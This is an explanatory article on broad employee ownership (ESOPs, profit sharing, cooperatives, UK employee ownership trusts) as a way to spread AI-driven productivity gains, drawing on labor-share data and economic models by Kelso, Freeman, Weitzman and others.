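# Broad employee ownership as a way to distribute productivity gains from AI

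## Forms of employee ownership and the AI question

Broad-based employee ownership means that most of a company's workers, not only its executives, own company stock or have a trust hold it for them. People often discuss it together with profit sharing, which pays workers part of the company's profit but gives them no stock. Both ideas are far older than AI, but they returned to economic debate in 2025 and 2026 because of a worry that AI may raise output while income shifts from wages to profits. In that case, a household's gain would depend mostly on what it owns.

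US income statistics are consistent with the worry. The labor share is the part of output that workers receive as wages and benefits; the rest, the capital share, goes to owners. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the labor share of the nonfarm business sector at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the preceding year, output per hour rose 2.1% and real hourly compensation rose 1.0%. On a separate measure, from the Commerce Department, pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income.

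Neither number isolates the effect of AI, though. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the nonfarm series, which peaked at 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. Most of the decline came before people used chatbots at work, so AI's effect, if it has had one yet, would add to an older trend.

Households usually share in profits by owning stock, which is very unequally distributed in the United States. According to *Employee Ownership by the Numbers* (2026), from the National Center for Employee Ownership (NCEO), a US nonprofit, the Federal Reserve's 2022 household survey found that 34% of families in the bottom half of the income distribution held any stock, against more than 95% in the top tenth. Among families that held stock, the median holding was about $12,600 in the bottom half and nearly $608,000 in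 the top tenth. In the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Barr said that the bottom half of households held less than 3% of total wealth and the top tenth held 59%. Barr also described a scenario, not a forecast, in which a few AI firms dominate and the returns go mainly to their owners.

### Do the gains reach wages?

Workers without stock could still gain if employers turned higher productivity into higher pay, but in Denmark employers mostly haven't done so yet. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) matches a survey of 25,000 workers to official pay records. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots can help with, from accountants to teachers, and chatbot users reported saving 2.8% of their working hours on average. The paper compares the time each worker reported saving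 with the change in earnings that worker attributed to chatbots, and estimates that only 3–7% of the productivity gain reached pay, which is a raise of at most 0.2% for the average user.

The 3–7% pass-through estimate rests on workers' own reports, and Humlum and Vestergaard warn that the pay records are too noisy to confirm such a precise rate. The records can still rule out large raises. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a revision of the same study, follows pay to December 2024 and excludes average effects above 2%. Low pass-through is not unique to AI, since earlier research that they cite found that 5–15% of a firm's productivity gains reached its workers. The estimate also doesn't prove that shareholders got the rest. The company accounts in the study stop in 2022, and 85% of chatbot users reported putting the saved time into other tasks.

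In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) surveyed German tax advisers and showed a random subset of them expert estimates of how much of their profession's work a computer could already do, which for tax clerks was 100%. These advisers then expected higher revenue and profit but barely changed their wage expectations. This is roughly what one would expect if owners mean to keep the gain, though the study covers one profession with a fixed fee schedule, and expectations can turn out wrong. How much that would hurt depends on who the owners are. In Bayraktar's (2026) model, in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, the breadth of ownership is one of several assumptions that determine whether automation raises or lowers household consumption.

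### The main forms

"Employee ownership" covers arrangements that have little in common. The table sorts them by who benefits, what they pay and whether they include voting rights.

| Form | Who gets it | What it pays | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), US | Generally all full-time staff after a year's service | Company stock in a retirement account, at no charge to the worker; cash after the worker leaves or retires | In private companies a trustee votes, except on mergers, liquidation and similar events; in listed companies workers direct the votes of stock in their accounts |
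| Stock purchase plan | Employees who sign up and pay | Shares through payroll deductions, often at a discount of up to 15% | Yes, once the worker holds shares |
| Stock options | Whomever the company chooses | The right to buy stock later at a price fixed now; worthless if the stock stays below that price | None until the worker buys |
| Restricted stock | Whomever the company chooses | Shares that become the worker's own after a period of service | Depends on the grant; units carry none until they turn into shares |
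| Cash profit sharing | Staff under the company's plan or union contract | A part of yearly profit | None |
| Worker cooperative | Workers who join as members | A share of the surplus, often in proportion to hours worked | One member, one vote |
| Employee ownership trust, UK | All eligible employees, on the same terms | Bonuses out of profit, with up to £3,600 a year free of income tax | Trustees vote the shares |

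Stock-based compensation, mainly options and restricted stock, is the usual form of employee equity at technology companies. A company can grant it to everyone or to a handful of engineers. In a 2024 survey of listed US companies that NCEO cites, 92% provided some equity below the level of senior executives, and 63% offered it to hourly and similar staff. These figures are weak evidence of broad ownership because they count stock purchase plans, which don't benefit workers who can't afford to buy shares. *What We Know from Recent Research* (Blasi and Kruse, 2025) estimates that about 25 million Americans, 18% of employees, held some stake in their employer in 2022. It adds that equity plans other than ESOPs are much less likely to include the whole workforce.

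Employees can own a company without controlling it. An ESOP can hold every share of a private company whose workers have no vote on its board of directors. Those workers would profit from a successful AI system but would have had no say in whether to install it. Members of a cooperative do have a say, but there are few of them. Blasi and Kruse put the US total at roughly 10,000 workers in 900 to 1,000 firms.

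The forms also differ in what workers keep after losing their jobs, which is a large part of the AI question. Someone who leaves an ESOP company keeps the value of the stock already earned. A British employee ownership trust, a form Parliament created in 2014, must hold more than half of the company, and it holds the shares for the staff as a group, with no individual accounts. Employees get bonuses while they work there, but a worker displaced by automation has no stake to cash in. Cash profit sharing also leaves a displaced worker without a stake.

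### How a leveraged ESOP works

Most private-company ESOPs are "leveraged", meaning they buy their stock with borrowed money. Suppose a company's owner wants to retire and sell $10 million of stock to the staff.

1. The company sets up a trust for its employees. The trust borrows $10 million, usually from the company, which has itself borrowed from a bank or from the seller.
2. The trust buys the owner's shares and keeps them in a holding account as security for the loan.
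3. Each year the company pays a contribution into the trust, and the trust uses the money to repay the loan.
4. As the debt shrinks, the trust releases a matching portion of the shares into workers' individual accounts. With ten equal repayments, a tenth of the stock comes out each year.

The workers normally put in neither savings nor wages. The money comes from the company's future earnings, and so in part from their own work. (Whether companies quietly hold down wages to pay for it is an empirical matter, and a disputed one.)

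The trust usually divides the released stock in proportion to pay. If it releases $1 million of stock in a year and the payroll is $6 million, each worker receives stock worth one sixth of their salary, which is $10,000 for a worker who earns $60,000 and $40,000 for a manager who earns $240,000. This makes the stock awards as unequal as pay, although the law permits flatter formulas and some plans also consider years of service.

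If AI made the company twice as valuable, the loan would stay at $10 million and the shares would be worth $20 million. The next tenth of the shares released would be worth $2 million, the worker earning $60,000 would receive $20,000, and the stock already in the accounts would also double in value. An ESOP could spread the gains from automation this way, and the amounts workers receive can be generous.

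Suppose instead that automation cut the payroll to $4 million and left the share price unchanged. A remaining worker earning $60,000 would get $15,000 from the same $1 million release, and the people who had lost their jobs would get none of it. Tax law limits how much larger these allocations can get relative to pay, because a company can deduct contributions toward the loan's principal only up to a quarter of covered payroll, and $1 million is already a quarter of $4 million. A highly automated company worth $10 billion with a $100 million payroll could deduct at most $25 million a year in contributions toward buying its own stock for its staff. At that rate, and at a constant share price, buying the whole company would take 400 years. Dividends on the trust's shares can also go toward the debt, which could shorten this, but an ESOP's deductible contributions would still be tied to payroll,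 which AI may shrink.

Who ends up with the stock also depends on vesting, the process by which a worker gains a permanent right to it. US law lets a plan grant this right all at once after three years of service or in steps of 20% a year from the second year to the sixth. A worker who leaves early forfeits the unvested part, which the plan typically shares among those who stay. If an employer lays off more than about a fifth of the participants, however, the Internal Revenue Service presumes that the plan has partly ended, and the laid-off workers vest in full.

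A plan may also count each employee's pay only up to a cap, which is $360,000 in 2026. If the $6 million payroll in the example is the total after applying the cap, an executive paid $1 million would receive $60,000 of stock instead of $167,000. Companies can and do give executives additional options and restricted stock outside the plan.

ESOPs have substantial tax advantages. The company deducts its contributions, and workers owe no income tax until they take money out. An owner who sells at least 30% of a private company to an ESOP can defer capital gains tax, potentially forever, as Jack Moriarty of the Lafayette Square Institute explains in an essay for American Compass, a conservative think tank. If the company is an S corporation, its profits count as income of its shareholders. When an ESOP trust is the only shareholder, no federal income tax is due on those profits, because the trust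 is exempt. By NCEO's count, two thirds of private-company plans are in S corporations, so taxpayers at large pay a good part of the cost.

### Kelso's argument and the law of 1974

Louis Kelso, the San Francisco lawyer and investment banker who invented the ESOP, had a worry much like the present one about AI. In the 1950s he wrote *The Capitalist Manifesto* with the philosopher Mortimer Adler. According to NCEO's *The History of ESOPs* (2026), they argued that machines had historically made workers more productive and therefore better paid, but that the next generation of machines would arrive too fast for that and would make many well-paying jobs permanently obsolete. People who owned capital would do very well and people who lived on wages would struggle, so wage earners had to acquire capital too.

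Employees couldn't afford to buy their companies. Kelso noticed that the rich often bought companies with borrowed money and repaid the lender from the companies' own profits. No bank would make such a loan to a group of employees, so in a leveraged ESOP the company borrows on their behalf and carries the risk itself.

NCEO's history says Kelso's predictions have come true, citing relatively stagnant real wages since 1974 and a rise of about 3,800% after inflation in a stock market investment. Those figures support the claim that capital paid better than work, but they don't show that machines permanently destroyed well-paying jobs on a large scale. That was the premise of Kelso's argument, and AI reopens the question. Kelso wanted workers to have a second income from capital alongside their wages, but the ESOP became a retirement plan. A worker who loses a job at forty gets a sum of money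 from it, perhaps after a delay, and then has no further share in the company's capital.

Few companies risked using Kelso's idea while its tax status was uncertain. Kelso met Senator Russell Long, who chaired the Senate's tax committee, and Congress included the employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) in the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974. Long then steered 17 ESOP bills through Congress in 12 years. He called Kelso's plan "Huey Long without the Robin Hood", a reference to his father, who had been a famous advocate of taking from the rich.

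### How many people have it

Fifty years of tax incentives have produced a large number of ESOPs. The latest NCEO count, from filings for 2023, is 6,609 plans at 6,411 companies, with 15.1 million participants and just over $2 trillion in assets. About 11 million participants are current employees, and most of the others have left or retired but still have money in the plan. NCEO's *A Statistical Snapshot of ESOPs* (2026) puts the current employees at about 8% of the private-sector workforce.

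Most of that is not employee ownership in Kelso's sense. The split between private and listed companies makes this plain:

| | Private companies | Listed companies |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | 6,098 | 511 |
| Current employees in plans | 2.1 million | 8.9 million |
| Total plan assets | $363 billion | $1,693 billion |
| Of which stock in the employer | $239 billion (66%) | $159 billion (9%) |

Four in five employees with ESOPs work at listed companies, where the ESOP is typically one part of an ordinary retirement savings plan. Nine tenths of the money in these plans is in other investments. Blasi and Kruse report that such plans usually own less than 2% of the company. An estimated 3,400 private companies have the strong version, in which the trust owns most or all of the firm. All private-company ESOPs together cover about 1.6% of private-sector workers.

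Another 5,208 retirement plans resemble ESOPs but are not legally ESOPs. NCEO's *Employee Stock Ownership Plan (ESOP) Facts* (2026) describes them as mostly profit-sharing plans with at least a fifth of their assets in the employer's stock. They cover another 831,448 workers. Their number has risen by more than half since 2015, while the number of true ESOPs fell slightly, from 6,669 to 6,609. Companies started 309 new ESOPs in 2023, covering 56,663 employees. At that pace, and if no existing plan closed, covering another 1% of the private workforce would take about 24 years. Plan assets grew by 57% between 2013 and 2023 while membership grew by 8%, according to a Labor Department report summarized in NCEO's *New DOL Report on Its Employee Ownership Initiative*.

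### Who has proposed it as an answer to AI

Recent advocates come from several political directions, and the policies they request are modest compared with the problem they describe. In American Compass, Moriarty argues that the best way to secure workers' future is to make them owners of the machines, as the economist Richard Freeman had argued about robots in 2015. He asks Congress to pass the American Ownership and Resilience Act, a bipartisan bill that would let the Commerce Department run an investment facility to help finance employee buyouts, by his account at no subsidy cost to taxpayers. In *Millions of business owners are about to retire*, Helmer and Johnson (2026) of the Aspen Institute, a Washington policy organization, start from the record-low labor share and the rush of businesses into AI. They point to the same bill, to state financing laws such as Colorado's, and to state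 centers that advise owners on selling to their staff.

A 2026 essay in Time, republished by the Clinton Foundation, calls for wider employee ownership at companies of every size and for public pension funds and other large investors to help finance it. Several of the allies it lists want something different. Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, called for broader ownership of capital in general. OpenAI proposed a wealth fund, which could pay people regardless of who employs them. Barr listed education, training, competition and tax policy among the decisions that will determine how widely the gains are shared, and did not mention employee ownership.

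The Labor Department already has a Division of Employee Ownership. *Time* reports that the Biden administration launched it with more than $50 million and that President Trump has continued to support its mission. NCEO says the division has an "extremely limited budget" and one full-time staff member.

The companies these writers hope to convert do not match the problem they describe. The buyout proposals are for private businesses whose owners are about to retire. Moriarty's main example is manufacturing, where 98% of firms have fewer than 500 employees and half of those smaller firms have an owner over 55. Such firms may well use AI, and after a buyout their workers would share in the gains. But the largest AI profits could arise at chip makers and AI laboratories, which have no retiring founder looking for a buyer, so a facility for financing successions would not help convert them.

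## What economic models predict

Economists have given different reasons why employee ownership might matter when machines do more of the work. It could redirect the income from machines, get people to work harder, keep them employed in a slump, or slow automation down. The predictions depend heavily on who makes the decisions. A company whose owners share some profit with workers hires and automates differently from one whose workers vote on hiring and automation. Most of the models describe profit sharing or cooperatives, so they may not apply directly to an American ESOP.

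### Freeman's three laws

The Harvard labor economist Richard Freeman (2018), in *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work*, reduced the problem to three "laws of robo-economics", a play on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics:

1. Robots, by which he also means AI software, become better substitutes for people at work over time.
2. Technology makes these substitutes cheaper, which pushes wages down wherever people compete with them.
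3. The effect on incomes depends on who owns the machines.

Software can reduce wages when it is both a close substitute for workers and cheaper than they are. A fall in the price of software that does only part of a clerk's job may make the clerk more valuable. But if the software can do the whole job for $12 an hour, employers have no reason to pay a clerk $30. In the extreme case, where machines are perfect substitutes for workers, adding a machine affects wages the same way as adding a worker. Freeman cites an estimate that industrial rob, prices fell by about half between 1990 and 2005 in six rich countries, and by about four fifths after adjusting for quality.

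Employers will still find work for people as long as people and machines differ in what they do relatively cheaply, but Freeman worries about what that work will pay. New occupations might appear, as they did after earlier waves of automation, but employers would have the most to gain from automating the well-paid ones. Freeman acknowledged in 2018 that US productivity and employment figures did not yet show his forecast coming true.

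The statement about ownership is more certain because it is nearly true by definition that a machine's earnings go to whoever has the right to them. It is harder to work out who that is. If ten call centers buy the same AI system and compete by cutting prices until the savings are gone, their shareholders gain nothing, even though they own or rent the machines. The gains go to the company that sold the system and to customers, who pay less.

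### From owning capital to owning the employer

Freeman's argument supports workers owning capital, but it doesn't necessarily support their owning stock in the company they work for. Employer stock insures against only one of the ways AI can end a job. Suppose a bookkeeper who holds $50,000 of the employer's stock loses the job to AI. If the employer automated the work and kept the savings, the stock should rise and make up for some of the lost pay, which is the case advocates have in mind. But if a competitor automated first and took the customers, or the customers began to do their own bookkeeping with AI, the bookkeeper would lose the job and the stock would fall too. The same $50,000 in a fund that owns a bit of every listed company would include the competitor and the seller of the AI system.

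Freeman included the employer anyway for practical reasons, mainly because ownership may raise productivity, with the higher output paying for the workers' share. He also thought employee ownership was politically easier than the alternatives. In a 2016 poll he cites, supporters of employee ownership outnumbered opponents by 72 percentage points among Democrats and 39 among Republicans, though the question mentioned sharing in a company's success and not its losses. A Gallup poll a year later found that a small majority opposed a universal basic income for people who lose jobs to AI.

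He didn't think wider employee ownership would be enough. He roughly estimated that it might add about 5% to median income, which wouldn't offset a large shift of income toward the owners of machines. So he also recommended pension funds and public investment funds that own capital across the whole economy.

A diversified fund would give workers capital with less risk than shares in their employer would. Employee ownership is therefore justified only if it also changes something inside the company.

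### The free-rider problem

Employee ownership could encourage workers to put in more effort, but the incentive weakens as more people share the reward. If a company with 1,000 workers splits 10% of its profit equally among them, a worker who finds a way to add $1,000 to profit adds $100 to the pool and receives 10 cents of it. If the workers owned the entire company, that worker would still receive only $1. In a company of ten people with the same 10% plan, the worker would receive $10.

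If all 1,000 workers make the extra effort and each adds $1,000, the pool grows by $100,000 and each gets $100. If each worker values the lost comfort at $50, they would all be better off making the effort, but each would do better still by leaving it to the other 999.

One reply is that co-workers monitor each other and can often see who is slacking when a manager can't. Freeman cites survey research in which workers with a stake in the company were more likely to monitor colleagues and to stay loyal to the employer. But confronting a colleague is unpleasant too, and someone who prevents a $1,000 loss this way also earns 10 cents, so monitoring has the same free-rider problem.

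Reciprocity could solve the free-rider problem. Many people will pull their weight if others do, and resent those who don't, regardless of the size of the check. In a team of eight who see each other daily, a slacker may lose the help and goodwill of the other seven, which matters far more than 10 cents. *Unit 6 The firm*, an economics textbook chapter, explains more generally that the success of joint work depends on people's preferences and their strategies for discouraging free riding. Companies can help by tying bonuses to small groups, or by giving workers a say in decisions along with the money. Whether this works can't be derived from the arithmetic of profit sharing and has to be measured. The measured effects on productivity are positive but small on average.

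Automation changes the problem in ways that partly offset each other. Free riding is less of a problem in a company that needs only ten people, but additional effort may also matter less there if machines do most of what determines profit. Showing the employer how to automate a task becomes more valuable just when workers have the most reason not to do it. A worker in the 1,000-person company who does this gets 10 cents for every $1,000 of profit and may lose a salary of $60,000. A profit share that ends with the job can't make up for that loss, but a promise of retraining or a large block of stock that the worker keeps might.

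### Weitzman's share economy

In *Macroeconomic Implications of Profit Sharing* (1986), MIT economist Martin Weitzman argued that profit sharing changes an employer's reasons for hiring and firing. His case for it doesn't depend on anyone working harder.

In his example, General Motors pays $24 an hour and the average hour of labor brings in $36. GM hires until one more hour would bring in only $24, because it would lose money on any hour after that. Suppose the workers then agree to take two thirds of the average revenue per hour instead of a fixed wage. Two thirds of $36 is $24, so their pay is the same at first. But one more hour, which still brings in $24, now adds only $16 to the labor bill, leaving GM $8. GM would gain by hiring more people and selling more cars at lower prices.

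The difference matters most in a slump. If demand falls so that the average hour brings in $30 and the last hour only $20, a fixed wage of $24 means GM loses $4 on that last hour and lays people off. Under the sharing contract, the last hour costs GM about $13.33, so it keeps all its workers, but everyone's pay drops to $20 an hour.

Most real plans combine a base wage with a share of profit:

pay per worker = base wage + share × (profit before bonuses ÷ number of workers)

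Under this formula, a company gains from hiring another worker as long as they add more revenue than the *base wage*. The percentage of profit that goes to workers changes their income but not how many people the company hires. If workers receive 80% of their pay as base wage and 20% as a profit share, companies hire as if wages had fallen by a fifth without a drop in consumer demand.

Weitzman's prediction is about how an economy reacts to shocks. In his model, sharing and wage economies reach the same outcome in the long run, once companies and workers have adjusted their contracts. *The Natural Rate in a Share Economy* (1987), which uses a model in which people search for jobs, also finds that equilibrium unemployment is the same in both systems. In that model, sharing companies change their output less after a shock, which could make the whole economy either more or less stable. Another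 critic, William Nordhaus, denied that a share economy would have what Weitzman liked to call a standing "excess demand for labor". In his *Comment on "Can the Share Economy Conquer Stagflation?"*, Weitzman replied that the phrase was only a heuristic and that nothing of substance depended on it.

Weitzman also tried to measure the effect in Japan, where bonuses made up about a quarter of pay but followed profits only loosely. In data for 1958 to 1983, when profits were 10% below trend, bonuses were about 1.4% lower than they would otherwise have been. He concluded that only around 3% of Japanese pay responded automatically to profit, so the system should work like a 3% wage cut. He thought this was large enough to matter but too small to explain all of Japan's low unemployment.

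The same hiring rule applies to a choice between a worker and a machine. Suppose a machine can do an hour's work for $20. A company that pays a $24 wage saves $4 by switching. A company that pays an $18 base wage plus a $6 profit share saves only the $18, so switching would reduce its profit. Profit sharing protects the job only until the machine's price drops below $18 or the contract comes up for renewal. Weitzman had recessions in mind, which are temporary, whereas AI that keeps getting cheaper would cost less than the base wage within a few years.

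This argument gives little support to the ESOP. Weitzman found no hard economic reason why paying workers in stock would lead a company to hire the unemployed. Stock contributions generally rise with payroll, so hiring another worker costs as much as before. He conceded that stock might moderate wage demands or motivate people somewhat, and he saw a case for temporary tax relief when workers buy a plant that would otherwise close.

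### Why worker-owners may resist new members

Profit sharing encourages a company to hire, but its current workers have a reason to object. In Weitzman's GM example, each new hire brings in less than the average worker, so everyone's pay falls a little. Weitzman therefore insisted that management control hiring, and he wanted to limit tax breaks for profit sharing to workplaces where the union had given up restrictions on hiring. He expected workers' resistance to fade once labor was scarce, because companies could then add people only slowly.

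Harbaugh (2005) is less hopeful. Current workers lose from the arrangement, so the government would have to impose the efficient profit share. Companies and workers would both have reasons to evade it, and officials probably wouldn't know the right percentage for each firm. Harbaugh contrasts this with employee stock. The value of shares a worker already holds depends on total profit, not profit per worker, so a hire who adds to profit raises their value.

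The dilution problem appears in its simplest form when workers themselves control hiring. Benjamin Ward described this case in 1958, and Jaroslav Vanek and James Meade had developed the theory by the early 1970s. They assumed that a cooperative's members try to maximize income per member, whereas an ordinary company tries to maximize total profit.

A hypothetical software cooperative has ten members. It takes in $1.2 million a year and spends $200,000 on rent and equipment, which leaves $100,000 for each member. An eleventh member would add $80,000 a year and could earn only $60,000 elsewhere. An ordinary company would hire this person at $60,000 and make $20,000. If the cooperative admitted the same person, it would split $1.08 million eleven ways, or about $98,200 each, so each existing member would lose about $1,800 a year.

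Then one of the ten leaves, a person whose work added $85,000. The remaining nine have several choices:

| What the nine members do | Surplus to divide | Income per member |
|---|---|---|
| Admit a new member who does the same work | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Leave the job empty | $915,000 | $101,667 |
| Hire an employee for $60,000 | $940,000 | $104,444 |
| Buy a machine that does the same work for $30,000 a year | $970,000 | $107,778 |

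For the nine members, buying the machine is the best of these options and admitting a new member is the worst. A new member in effect costs them $100,000, an equal share of the surplus, so any machine that costs less looks attractive. An ordinary company would compare the machine with a $60,000 wage, so paying $80,000 a year for it would be a waste of money. A cooperative that refuses on principle to hire non-members could pay that price and still raise income per head to about $102,200.

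In this theory, success makes members less willing to admit newcomers. If the price of the cooperative's software doubled, the ten original members would earn $220,000 each, while an eleventh would add $160,000. The gap between each member's earnings and the newcomer's contribution would grow from $20,000 to $60,000. A boom that leads ordinary companies to hire can therefore lead a cooperative to shrink. If AI companies were cooperatives of this kind, their profits would go to a small and perhaps shrinking group.

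Meade's remedy was to let newcomers join on a smaller share. If the eleventh member accepted $70,000, the other ten would have $101,000 each, so everyone would gain. Weitzman doubted that this would work for long, because members doing equal work for unequal pay tend to quarrel and the newcomers' rate could become as rigid as any other wage. He cites with approval the gloomier conclusion of an earlier Russian economist, Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, that members of a failing cooperative gradually leave for better jobs, while those of a thriving one hire outsiders at the going wage, as in the table, and gradually become ordinary capitalists.

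The theory probably exaggerates. Real members may care about jobs for their neighbors and children, or want the business to grow, and Weitzman conceded that the model might not be entirely appropriate. Members are also unlikely to vote themselves out of work, so a cooperative would probably automate as people left. That would be easier on its current workers than layoffs, but it wouldn't help anyone outside the cooperative.

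In an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), managers decide whom to hire, so members cannot veto new hires. Hiring still causes some dilution, because the plan releases a fixed amount of stock each year and each member receives more of it when the payroll is smaller.

### The AI layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) looks beyond a single company to an industry in which every company can replace workers with AI. It finds that companies automate more than is good for their own profits, and that giving workers a share of those profits barely slows automation.

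Suppose an industry has seven identical companies, and one of them saves $35,000 by replacing a worker who earns $50,000 with AI that costs $15,000. The worker finds other income equal to 30% of the old pay and is $35,000 worse off. The worker would have spent half of that money on the industry's products, so the industry loses $17,500 in sales. The seven companies share this loss equally, so the one that automated loses $2,500 and the other six lose a total of $15,000. Economists call such a cost to others an externality, and in this case it results from lower consumer demand.

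Each additional task is harder to hand over to AI, so a company will keep automating until integrating one more task costs $32,500, which is its saving minus its own small share of the lost sales. If all seven companies could make a binding agreement, they would stop when that cost reached $17,500. A company that holds back alone gains nothing, because it misses out on the savings and still loses customers when its rivals lay off workers.

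Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas set the wage in their formal model to 1 and express the other quantities relative to it. They chose the values to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of competing companies | 7 |
| w | Cost of a task when a person does it | 1 |
| c | Cost of a task when AI does it | 0.3 |
| s = w − c | Saving per automated task | 0.7 |
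| λ | Part of workers' income that they spend on the industry's products | 0.5 |
| η | Part of a displaced worker's pay that a new job or benefits replace | 0.3 |
| ℓ = λ(1 − η)w | Sales the industry loses per automated task | 0.35 |
| k | How steeply the cost of integrating AI rises | 1 |
| ε | Part of profit that companies pay to workers | 0 to 1 |

Without profit sharing, each company automates a fraction (s − ℓ/N)/k = 0.65 of its tasks. The fraction that would maximize the companies' combined profit is (s − ℓ)/k = 0.35. The paper calls the excess of 0.30 the wedge. At 0.65, the companies gain about a quarter of the profit that automation would have brought them at 0.35. Workers' total income from jobs and benefits falls to about 55% of its original level, compared with about 76% at 0.35.

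Now suppose that every company pays a part ε of its profit to workers, who spend half of it on the industry's products. Some of the profit then comes back as sales. A company that destroys demand also reduces this return flow, so it feels a bit more of the damage. Proposition 3 of the paper gives the new wedge:

wedge = ℓ(N − 1)(1 − λε) / [k(N − λε(N − 1))]

The expression N − λε(N − 1) acts as an effective number of competitors. When this number is lower, each company bears more of the loss it causes.

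| Profit paid to workers | Effective competitors | Tasks automated | Excess automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 65.0% | 0.300 |
| 10% | 6.7 | 64.8% | 0.298 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 63.6% | 0.286 |
| All | 4 | 61.3% | 0.263 |

Giving workers 10% of profit, which is generous compared with real plans, eliminates less than a hundredth of the excess. Giving them all of it eliminates only an eighth. (At exactly 100%, owners would have no reason to prefer one rate of automation over another, so that row is best read as a limit.) The effect is limited because some of the profit doesn't return to the industry as sales. If workers get 10% of profit and spend half of that on the industry's products, only 5 cents of each dollar of profit returns. The excess would disappear only if workers received all the profit and spent all of it on the industry's products.

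Even this small benefit depends on the basic model's assumption that owners spend none of their profit in the industry. In an extension where they spend some, their spending also reduces the excess, through the same kind of formula. Moving a dollar from owners to workers then helps only to the extent that workers spend more of it in the industry than owners would.

In the model, a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it imposes on rivals, 0.30 here or $15,000 in the dollar example, reduces automation to 0.35. A tax on profits does not change the level of automation, because it takes the same percentage of profit at any level. A universal basic income does not change it either. The basic-income campaigner Scott Santens, in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, objects that the paper assumes this result by defining a basic income as a flat sum that cannot affect the decision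 to automate. He argues that a basic income might help people retrain or hold out for a better job, which would raise η. The same objection applies to profit sharing, which in this model can affect automation only through what workers buy.

The size of the trap depends largely on η and λ. If displaced workers quickly found jobs that paid as well as their old ones, η would be 1 and the excess would be zero. Past studies found large and lasting losses for displaced workers, which supports the paper's assumption, but the authors say that AI layoffs are not yet large enough for the damage to profits to show. λ is the share of income spent on the industry's products, and nobody spends half their income on one ordinary industry. With a more realistic 5%, the excess falls from 0.30 to 0.03. The authors reply that layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in every other, so a single-industry model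 understates the problem. That is a fair reply, but owners' spending across the whole economy would then count too.

The trap also depends on the number of competitors. A monopolist bears the whole loss from its own layoffs and so does not automate too much, which means the trap should be worst in fragmented industries that use AI, such as customer support. The model applies much less to a chip maker or AI laboratory with few rivals. More capable AI makes the trap worse, because each company hopes to take customers from the others by producing more, and those gains cancel out when every company does it. But prices fall in that case, and the paper acknowledges that its measure leaves out the benefit to consumers.

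Above all, the wedge measures excess automation, not inequality. Paying workers all of the profit would redistribute about as much as a company could, and in the table it moves the result from 0.300 to 0.263. Someone who wants to spread the returns from automation can accept the whole model and still favor profit sharing. The model also doesn't show which workers would receive the money, because it treats them as one group, whether or not they still have jobs.

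### Why companies share profit anyway

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also conclude that no company would share profit voluntarily. For each dollar the owners give workers, the workers spend 50 cents in the industry, and the company gets back a seventh of that, about 7 cents. With more competitors, it gets back even less. Profit sharing would therefore require a legal mandate.

Weitzman had given a similar explanation for why so few companies adopted his scheme. The benefits of steady employment go to people outside the company, such as the unemployed and the shops where they would spend their wages, so a company and its workers ignore those benefits when they negotiate. He compared steady employment to clean air and proposed tax incentives.

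Yet Freeman reports that 45% of US private-sector workers in 2014 owned company stock, held stock options, or received profit sharing or gain sharing (a bonus for meeting a group target such as lower costs). This is consistent with the calculation, which shows only that consumer demand is too weak a motive for sharing. Owners need to recover the other 93 cents in some other way, and the model leaves out the likely ones. Its workers can't work harder or quit, and they don't bargain for part of the profit. Real companies may recover the money through greater effort, lower turnover, or fewer disputes with a union. They may also pay a profit share in place of wages that workers would otherwise have received, which is called wage substitution. In that case, sharing transfers little from owners to workers.

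These motives also determine who gets a share. An owner who wants to prevent resignations will give stock to the people who are hardest to replace, and at an AI company those are a few researchers and engineers. An owner who wants to avoid a strike will share with workers who could stop production. A clerk whose job software can do for $12 an hour has neither kind of leverage. Past voluntary plans came from companies that needed most of their workers, so they may not predict what companies that don't will do. Freeman urged governments to experiment with ownership policies early because companies still needed people to put the new machines to work and later might not.

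## Comparisons of firms with and without employee ownership

Owners who give workers a stake usually hope to recover the cost through higher productivity. Researchers have looked for this gain for five decades, mostly by comparing companies with and without employee ownership. In *The Role of Employee Ownership, Financial Participation, and Decision-Making*, Del Sordo (2024) describes the measured effects on performance as slightly positive, often marginal, and dependent on the kind of company and the country.

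### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparisons of companies at a single point in time tend to favor employee ownership strongly. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Blasi reported initial results in which manufacturing plants with ESOPs had 20% higher labor productivity than plants without them. A later estimate, apparently from the same project, is about 6%, but it covers only the change when plants adopted an ESOP. Some of the other 14 points could be benefits that take many years to build up, but much of the gap probably existed before the plants adopted ESOPs.

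These comparisons have a selection problem, because companies that adopt employee ownership already differ from those that don't. The Kenan Institute's *Should Companies Buy Into Employee Ownership?* (2022) raises the concern that the companies that can afford to give away stock may be the ones that expect high profits. Leveraged ESOPs are also screened by lenders, since a bank won't lend against the future earnings of a company it expects to fail.

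Firms with employee ownership also tend to have other practices that could raise productivity. In the surveys that Blasi and Kruse summarize, 70% of ESOP employees had received training in the past year, compared with 47% of other employees, and 71% had profit sharing, compared with 34%. If a comparison doesn't control for training, any productivity gains from training will look like effects of the ESOP.

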